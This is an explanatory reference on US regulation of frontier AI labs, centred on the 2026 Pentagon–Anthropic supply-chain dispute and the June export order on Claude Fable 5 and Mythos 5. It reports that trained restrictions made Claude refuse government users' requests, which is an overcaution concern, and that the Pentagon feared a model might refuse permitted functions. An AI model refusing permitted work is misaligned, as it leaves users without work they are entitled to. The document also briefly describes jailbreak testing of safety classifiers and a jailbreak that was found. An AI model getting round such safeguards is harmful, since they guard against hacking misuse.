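# How governments regulate frontier AI labs when the rules are unclear

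## How governments act on AI labs, and six tests of a lawful relationship

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and China has several. There are few frontier labs because training a leading model takes more computing power than most firms can buy. The European Union and a few American states have passed laws about such models. The US Congress has passed no general law on what a lab may release, so federal officials have mostly used powers they already held for other purposes.

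On June 12, 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order came in a letter at 5:21 p.m. that gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company had to switch both models off for everyone.

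States have several reasons to want a say in what a lab releases, and computer security is the most pressing. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Mythos became known because it could find and exploit software flaws, and Anthropic at first shared it only with selected partners. The same skill can help a bank patch its systems or a thief break into them. Officials also worry about foreign states. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, relays a Reuters report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in the June letter of use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. A release can also be hard to undo. A lab can switch off a model on its own servers, but anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the model, can keep running it.

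Anthropic, at least, agrees that governments should have some power of this kind, but objects to how it is used. In its statement protesting the June order, the company also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

### From statute to request

A government can act on a single company in at least seven ways. The table lists them from most to least formal, based on US practice.

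| Form | Who issues it | Whether it binds | How a company can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Yes, everyone within its scope | A suit claiming that it breaches the constitution |
| Rule | An agency, using power that a statute gives it | Yes, everyone within its scope | Comments on the draft, then a suit claiming that the agency exceeded its power, skipped a step or acted arbitrarily |
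| Guidance | An agency | No, though it shows how the agency will read the law | With difficulty: courts often wait until the agency applies it to someone |
| Order | An agency, or the president where a statute allows | Yes, the company it names | An appeal inside the agency if one exists, then a suit |
| License | The agency that runs the licensing scheme | Yes: acting without the license is unlawful | An application, an appeal inside the agency, sometimes a suit |
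| Contract term | A government buyer | Yes, a company that signs | Refusal to sign, or a claim for breach before a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims |
| Request | Any official | No | Refusal, or a suit if the request amounts to coercion |

The structure is similar outside the United States, though the names differ. An EU regulation is a statute in this sense, and a company can challenge a decision of the European Commission, the EU's executive, in the General Court in Luxembourg.

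A president's executive order fits the scheme badly because it commands agencies, and it binds a company only where a statute gives the president that power. On June 2, 2026, President Trump directed agencies to build a framework under which labs could volunteer their most advanced models for review before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The same order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, as the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out, so on paper labs were free to decline the review.

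The formality of a government act is a poor guide to how well a company can defend itself against it. Licenses are the best example. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an is-informed letter, which privately tells it that it now needs a license for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the letter lets the bureau avoid the delay of making a rule, and that officials had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The June letter, which was of this kind, required Anthropic to get a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts the government's export control functions from the provisions under which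 companies usually sue over arbitrary agency action. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute, but those arguments are harder to win.

A large enough buyer can set terms for much of a market through its contracts, though contract terms seem the mildest of the binding forms because a company can decline the contract. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, was considering privacy and security standards for contractors whose language models process government information. A company that declines can also lose more than the sale. In February 2026, according to R Street, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract language against domestic surveillance and autonomous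 weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. The label bars or limits the supplier's use in government work.

Requests are the hardest form of government action to see from outside. Officials use informal pressure, which US lawyers call jawboning, when they get a company to act by request or threat without using a legal power. There is little law on it, and what exists mostly concerns speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing views the government dislikes. The official in that case had allegedly pressured insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. A request to delay a software release may not involve speech, which would leave a company with little basis to sue. The force of a request depends largely on what the official can do next.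 David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix a flaw in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and that the export order followed its refusal. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and its results minor, but the next lab to receive such a request will know that refusing may lead to an order.

Individual acts of enforcement also become precedents, which eventually work together like a rule that nobody deliberately wrote, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes. Officials may have little choice. Just Security argued after the June order that, unless the government takes up broader safety regulation, the Commerce Department may have nothing to use except private, one-off letters.

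### What legal theory and procedure ask for

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known account of what goes wrong when a ruler governs case by case. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Rex decides each dispute ad hoc, without making rules. When he does make rules, he keeps them from the people who must follow them, makes them retroactive, or writes them so that nobody can understand them. His rules also contradict one another, demand things his subjects cannot do, and change too often for anyone to plan. Finally, he does not enforce the rules as he announced them.

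Reversing Rex's failures gives eight principles of legality. Laws should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and stable, and officials should follow the rules as announced, which Fuller called congruence. He thought of the eight principles as the government's side of a bargain in which people obey the law and can count on officials to judge them by the rules the government announced.

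A letter to one company does not fail Fuller's principles just because it names a company. Fuller was writing about enacted general rules, and he accepted that some tasks of government call for other forms, including what he called managerial direction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) notes. According to the same entry, the usual way to reconcile particular orders with general rules comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that every legal system needs particular orders, but that open and fairly stable general rules should guide the officials who make them. To assess an order, then, we should look for the general rule it applies, which may be precise, like a speed limit, or a looser standard, like a duty to drive reasonably.

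European Union law enforces several of Fuller's principles under the name of legal certainty. The EU's Court of Justice treats legal certainty as a general principle that binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Rules must be clear and precise, and people must be able to foresee how authorities will apply them. In *Gondrand Frères* (1981), a customs case, the Court held that a rule imposing a charge must let the payer know his rights and obligations without ambiguity. In *Skoma-Lux* (2007), Czech customs officers had fined a wine importer under an EU regulation that had not yet been published in Czech in the EU's official journal. The Court held that the state could not enforce the regulation against the company, even if the company could have learned its contents some other way. The principle also restricts retroactive measures, and a related doctrine protects expectations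 that an authority has created.

All of this concerns the rules, but a company that has just received an order will care at least as much about whether anyone will hear its side. Waldron, a legal philosopher, argues that Fuller's list needs a matching list of procedures, such as a hearing at which people can examine the evidence against them and answer it. *Rule of Law*, a basic account published by Cambridge University Press, includes both rules and procedures in its definition. Under that definition, officials may coerce people only under reasonably specific rules that already exist, and they must explain on reasonable demand how they applied those rules and let the people affected argue back.

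For the rule-making half, American agencies have had a procedure that lawyers call notice and comment since 1946, when Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act. Under section 553, which the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* reproduces, an agency proposing a rule first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The notice states the agency's legal authority and either the terms or substance of the proposal. Interested people may then submit data, views and arguments. The agency must consider them and include in the final rule a concise statement of its basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, and anyone with an interest may later petition to change or repeal it.

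The exceptions to the notice-and-comment requirement in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act cover most of what the federal government does with an AI lab. Section 553 excludes military and foreign affairs functions, which can include much of defense and export policy. It also excludes public contracts, including procurement terms, as well as loans, grants and benefits. An agency can issue guidance without notice. It can also skip notice for good cause if it finds that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest and includes that finding, with brief reasons, in the rule. Congress can exempt a particular program too, but only expressly, as the Congressional Research Service (2016) explains. The Act classes licensing decisions as orders, so section 553 does not cover them.

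Specialists have long thought the military and foreign affairs exception too broad. *Military and Foreign Affairs Function Rule-Making Under the APA*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, accepted that procedure must not hobble the government but argued that this concern had to be balanced against the value of early public participation in rule-making. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, recommended limiting the exception to matters that an executive order specifically requires officials to keep secret, but Congress did not change the text.

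Where the statutes stop, the Constitution still sets a floor. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take liberty or property without due process of law, and the leading case on how much process is due concerns a disability benefit. George Eldridge had received payments since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctors, told him of its tentative finding that he was no longer disabled, gave its reasons and invited more evidence. He disputed the finding in writing. The agency held to it, the payments stopped, and he sued, claiming a right to a hearing with evidence before the cutoff. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the Supreme Court that people must get some form of hearing before they finally lose property, "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner." To decide what kind of hearing, and when, courts weigh three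 factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure produces a mistake, and how much additional safeguards would lower that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the additional safeguards.

Eldridge lost because the Court thought that medical reports were a fairly reliable basis for deciding from written records, that he could have a full hearing later, and that he would receive back pay if he won at that hearing.

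For a frontier lab, the same factors point in different directions. The private interest may be a product with hundreds of millions of users, and a lab that wins its case late gets no equivalent of back pay for the customers it lost. Evidence that a model is dangerous is also much less settled than a doctor's report, so giving the lab a chance to answer it should catch more mistakes. But the government can cite national security, which judges rarely discount. A court might not even weigh these factors. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, so a lab under export controls would first have to show that it had some other property at stake.

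Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, objected that the test focuses on technique and neglects the values due process is meant to serve. If officials order a company to withdraw a product without telling it why, the company has a grievance of this kind, even if a hearing would have led to the same order.

### The six tests

These sources support six tests for any government act that binds or steers a lab. The list is this reference's synthesis, and no court or statute sets it out in this form.

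1. Authority: does a law already in force give this official the power to do this?
2. Publication: could the lab have read the rule, in terms it could follow, before officials applied it?
3. Hearing and reasons: did officials tell the lab why they were acting, and let it answer?
4. A negotiation channel on record: does the lab know which office can settle terms with it, and does a record show what they settled?
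5. Independent review: can the lab take the decision to someone who does not answer to the officials who made it?
6. Equal and lasting application: do officials treat comparable labs alike, and can a lab expect the terms to hold next month and under the next government?

Authority comes from Fuller's principle of congruence and from the demand that officials coerce only under existing rules. Publication combines his principles of publicity, prospectivity and clarity with legal certainty and the notice requirement of notice-and-comment rulemaking. Hearing and reasons come from *Mathews* and the agency's duty to explain a rule. Independent review follows from the separation of powers, since a hearing before the official who has already decided is worth little. Equal and lasting application combines generality and stability.

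The negotiation channel has the least support in legal philosophy. Legal philosophers write much more about rules and hearings than about bargaining, and a purist could object that the law should not be open to bargaining at all. But labs and officials do bargain. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic getting their latest models released through negotiations with many agencies, which sometimes disagreed with one another. If labs and officials are going to bargain anyway, a known office gives the lab someone whose promise it can rely on, and a record lets competitors and the public check whether the lab got a favor.

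Critics applied several of these tests to the June order within a day. The Cato Institute faulted it on publicity, prospectivity, legality and generality, though few facts were public at the time and many of those came from Anthropic. The tests don't show whether a decision was a good one, since officials could satisfy all six and still block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one.

### When there is no time for a hearing

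The tests are hardest to meet when national security is at stake. Suppose officials learn that a model already on sale helps strangers break into hospital networks. Notice and comment would take months, a public notice describing the flaw would reveal it to attackers, and an honest statement of reasons might expose an intelligence source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a more general version of this argument from the German jurist Carl Schmitt to the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. The argument is that somebody has to decide in a crisis, and if one crisis follows another, rules made through long deliberation will always be late. Frontier AI could easily become a field where crises follow one another like this, because new models arrive every few months.

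The usual reply is that officials may act quickly and with much of the secrecy they seek, as long as they promptly give reasons and hear the company afterwards. American courts have long accepted later hearings in some fields. FindLaw's *Procedural Due Process Under the Fifth Amendment* describes an early case in which the Treasury seized the property of a revenue collector who owed it money and left him to sue for its return. The Supreme Court allowed the seizure, largely because governments had collected such debts that way for centuries. Justia's *Procedural Due Process* notes that the government may still seize a taxpayer's goods first if it grants a hearing later.

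In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on what the government could keep secret from a company. Ralls had bought several companies with wind farm sites. The committee, known as CFIUS, screens foreign purchases of American businesses, and it judged this one a threat to national security. The president then ordered Ralls to sell. A statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself, but the D.C. Circuit held that they could still review whether Ralls had received due process, and found that it had not. According to Ropes & Gray (2014), the ruling allowed the government to withhold classified material but required it to give Ralls the unclassified evidence. Ralls had met officials and submitted material during the review, but this was not an adequate hearing because the company never learned what the committee's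 concerns were and so could not respond to them.

*Ralls* requires more than the usual reply does, since the court held that the company should have been heard before the president decided. But the case may help a lab less than it first appears to. Ralls already owned the companies under state law, and a lab that needs permission to serve customers abroad has a weaker property claim.

Governments can also write the emergency procedure in advance, as many countries had done with public health powers before the COVID-19 pandemic, so that everyone knows who may act and for how long. The risk, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises, is that the lighter emergency procedure gradually becomes the normal one.

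A later hearing also protects a lab less the longer it takes to arrive. Eldridge faced a wait of more than a year between losing his payments and getting a decision after a hearing, and a year can be longer than a model's commercial life. The administration lifted the June controls on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), eighteen days after the letter and faster than most lawsuits reach a ruling. But that timing was at the government's discretion, so a lab cannot plan on it. A fixed deadline set by statute would be more reliable, and it could resemble the rule for restraining orders. When a US federal judge issues one without hearing the other side, it lapses after at most 14 days unless the judge finds good cause to extend it or the other side consents to an extension.

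## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a contract dispute that became a security designation

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024, and for a long time seemed satisfied with it. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), drawing mostly on undisputed facts.

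Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gives the public. Military users could, for instance, use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence or run offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks a target and fires without a human decision. Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to comply, because it could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

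In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. That is an engineering claim, which better models might eventually settle. His argument about surveillance was harder to settle, because he thought AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that lawmakers never anticipated. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would not prevent them.

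Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the disagreement was largely about who would decide the hard cases. Secretary Pete Hegseth had already answered that question for the whole department on January 9, 2026, when he issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

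### The deadline and the two posts

From December 2025, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded arguments and draft contract language by email. Judge Lin found the exchange respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one. He also argued his position publicly in a long January essay and a newspaper interview, while officials criticized the company in the press.

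Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He said he might instead force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defense. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

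Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, that would have stopped a military aircraft manufacturer from using Claude for payroll.

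The General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management complied the same day by cutting off access, and the Treasury followed on Monday. The legal paperwork for the designation came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated March 2, Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That same morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

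### Two statutes written with saboteurs in mind

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 out of concern that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack through their suppliers. The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes the procedure under section 4713.

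| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger covered | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate covered information technology |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it beforehand | Before the decision, with a chance to respond; in urgent cases, as soon as practicable afterwards |
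| Other safeguards | Consultation with procurement officials, a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, and an explanation to Congress of the milder measures considered | The determination must specify which kinds of procurement action the agency may take |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

Section 3252 omits the usual notice to a contractor, presumably because Congress expected the targets to be foreign adversaries, who generally have no due process rights. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements. Section 4713 is worded more loosely, and its definition does not include the word "adversary". Much of the litigation concerned whether an American company that openly refuses a contract term can fit either definition.

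### Two courts, two answers

Because challenges under the statutes go to different courts, Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, acted first, granting a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. The injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed without seeking an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal.

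On April 8, three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets its AI during a war. So for the next several months, the rest of the government could buy from Anthropic, but the Pentagon could exclude it and stop contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work.

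Anthropic also asked the Pentagon to reconsider the designation. The Pentagon reaffirmed it in the first week of June, according to Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. Anthropic complained that the government had been slow to tell it about the decision.

In her final ruling on August 27, Judge Lin held that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech in breach of the First Amendment, denied it due process under the Fifth, and violated section 3252 and the Administrative Procedure Act. She set aside the designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and granted a permanent injunction. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his powers, because the company had not argued it well enough, and she ruled for agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's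 Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The D.C. Circuit instead ruled against Anthropic on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 covered the risk the Pentagon described, that Anthropic had received due process, and that the exclusion was not retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the action (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and keep it out of defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

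Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, one designation was void and the other was in force, though both rested on nearly the same facts.

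### The government's case

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the government's central argument that a military has to know the tools it relies on will work when needed. In support, it noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It added that a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform.

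There is also a democratic argument. Elected leaders and their appointees answer to the public for how the country fights, within laws that Congress writes, while a supplier answers to its owners. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use therefore has a veto without a democratic mandate, and if several suppliers set different limits, commanders could end up with tools that each have different restrictions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a moderate version of this argument, saying that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that reserving control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government.

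Michael said, for example, that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their two prohibitions, but that the Pentagon would have to telephone for permission in real time. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer planning an operation could understandably take it as a demand for approval rights.

The government argued that buying from another vendor would not be enough, because Claude could still enter its systems through subcontractors. It also argued that courts should defer to the Pentagon's predictions about security. In an early analysis, Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation but granted that Claude raised some real concerns about vendor reliability.

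### Anthropic's case, and how the judges received it

Anthropic did not dispute that the Pentagon could stop buying from it. At the May hearing its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that ending purchases was the milder measure the law required, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Lin agreed, noting that Michael's memorandum never mentioned subcontractors and that ordinary rules already bar contractors from giving a debarred company most subcontracts above $45,000.

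Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the model is running on military systems. It said each new version is a whole new model, which the Pentagon tests and decides whether to install. In response, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation and argued instead that a future version might arrive secretly altered. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model. Judge Lin concluded that the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that officials did not trust the company.

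She also gave little weight to the incidents behind that distrust. The refusals had happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation while talking to a software vendor but had taken no action, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

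Katsas had a somewhat different concern. He wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform functions the contract allowed. An installed model cannot change, but that only partly addresses the worry, because the next model might refuse more, and testing might miss a refusal that appears only in unusual conditions. However, every lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so if that is enough to make a company a supply chain risk, the category could cover any lab.

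The two courts were interpreting statutes with different wording. Judge Lin held that section 3252 targets covert acts by an adversary, not open, stubborn bargaining. The D.C. Circuit majority was interpreting broader terms, "any person" and "otherwise manipulate." Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress's own words pointed to a narrower set of threats.

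The two courts disagreed more directly about speech. Both accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, so the question was whether that advocacy caused the punishment. Katsas saw the timing as evidence that it had not, because Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and the Pentagon kept offering it work until the negotiations collapsed. Judge Lin noted that Anthropic's contract terms had also been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. In his memorandum, Michael cited the company's hostility in the press as a reason its risk level had risen, and the two posts attacked its rhetoric and ideology. The dates alone cannot decide this, since Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a refusal of the contract and a public criticism. The memorandum is better evidence, and it supports Judge Lin's reading at least in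 part, because it lists the public criticism alongside the contract terms.

The process question looks clearer. Katsas held that prompt notice after the exclusion and a fair chance to contest it were enough. Judge Lin applied the *Mathews* factors and held that Anthropic should have been heard first, since nothing was urgent and a hearing could have cleared up the Pentagon's mistake about how Claude works. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the government had labeled a Chinese military company. That ruling required officials to disclose their unclassified evidence and let the company answer before labeling it, unless they could show a particular need for speed. Such a need is hard to find here, because the Pentagon set the deadline itself and gave itself six months to stop using the product it called dangerous.

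### When the customer is also the regulator

An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can walk away, and the supplier loses one sale. Hegseth could also try to forbid other companies to deal with Anthropic, and he could threaten to compel delivery. Having these government powers in reserve changes the negotiation over an ordinary contract clause. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask how the orders affected them.

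Courts give officials more latitude over contractors' speech when the government acts as a buyer, for example by ending a contract. Judge Lin held that a ban on private dealings with a company, announced to make an example of it, was an exercise of sovereign power and got no such latitude. The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban but never withdrew it. She noted that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban without citing it, by declining to renew contracts with firms that kept using Claude.

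Michael also held both roles, writing the risk assessment under section 3252 while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Pentagon regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, who has no stake in the deal. Michael said that a reorganization had given his office responsibility for AI risks, but nobody had amended the regulation. A negotiator who can declare the other side a security threat has an obvious temptation to use that power as leverage, whether or not Michael did so.

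The government can also regulate less visibly through procurement. Hegseth's January memorandum used contract terms, which are exempt from notice and comment, to set a policy for every AI company that wants military work. Because of the D.C. Circuit's decision, a company that rejects a term the Pentagon considers essential may risk exclusion from the department's whole supply chain. Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that this gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

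The terms that rival labs accepted are less clear. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break on February 27, and under the January memorandum any new contract should have contained the clause on lawful use. The deal reportedly also included a technical "safety layer." Amodei called the layer "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was judging a competitor on the day his company lost the business. If the reports are right, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording and relied on technology for its limits, while Anthropic wanted the limits in the contract. The Pentagon's preference for OpenAI's arrangement is a little odd, because it argued in court that restrictions built into a model make a supplier unreliable.

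### How the case does on the six tests

The government admitted that it had no authority for the ban on commercial dealings, and according to Judge Lin, it also had none for the section 3252 designation. Two appeals judges found that it had authority for the section 4713 designation, and one did not.

On *publication*, both statutes were public, and Anthropic had known since fall 2025 that the Pentagon wanted the clause. But nothing in either statute indicated that a supplier could be deemed a security risk for insisting on a contract term. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the September ruling widened what counts as a security risk and left contractors less certain of their legal position. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

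The Pentagon did poorly on *hearing and reasons*. Anthropic had known for months that officials disliked its terms, but it had no chance to answer the security allegations before the designation. Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal brief that it received a written determination dated March 3 only on March 19, ten days after it sued.

Michael and Amodei did have a *negotiation channel*, in which they discussed real drafts. Their emails are on record, but the public can read them only because the government filed them in court. The channel was weak because Michael could not bind his superiors, who announced the ban while he was still exchanging drafts.

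*Independent review* was the strongest part of the case. Judges in two courts examined the decision, and one of them overturned most of what officials had done. But the review was slow. The D.C. Circuit ruled almost seven months after the determination, and the exclusion stayed in force throughout.

The government did poorly on *equal and lasting application*. It had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years, then within a week treated them as a threat to national security. In April, while the Pentagon still excluded Anthropic, White House officials were discussing cooperation on the company's new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. A lab could not have predicted its standing from one month to the next. After this history, some people suspected that officials had aimed the June export order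 at Anthropic.

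## The June 2026 export control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

US security officials had worried for weeks about who could use Anthropic's strongest models before they learned of a flaw in one. As Herrera and Nolan recount in *The week that changed AI* (2026), Anthropic gave its Mythos model in April to 12 American technology and financial firms so they could find and patch holes in their own software before attackers found them. The program, Project Glasswing, then added about 40 more US companies, and the administration later approved a list of 111 organizations, many overseas. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when officials asked. But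 the Post reported that the episode damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before the next release.

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Among the most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous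 abilities. A source close to the company told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody objected.

### Four days from release to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable that week, found a narrower jailbreak, and told Anthropic about it. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the risk cyberattacks posed to the financial system. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies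 called officials that evening and the next morning.

The administration and Anthropic describe Friday, June 12, differently. An official told Axios that the administration talked with Anthropic for hours early in the day and failed to persuade it to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat," with no further details. Both accounts could be true if the morning's talks were about a software flaw and nobody raised export controls until later. Commerce Secretary Lutnick phoned Amodei to say a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had switched both models off by about 10 p.m.

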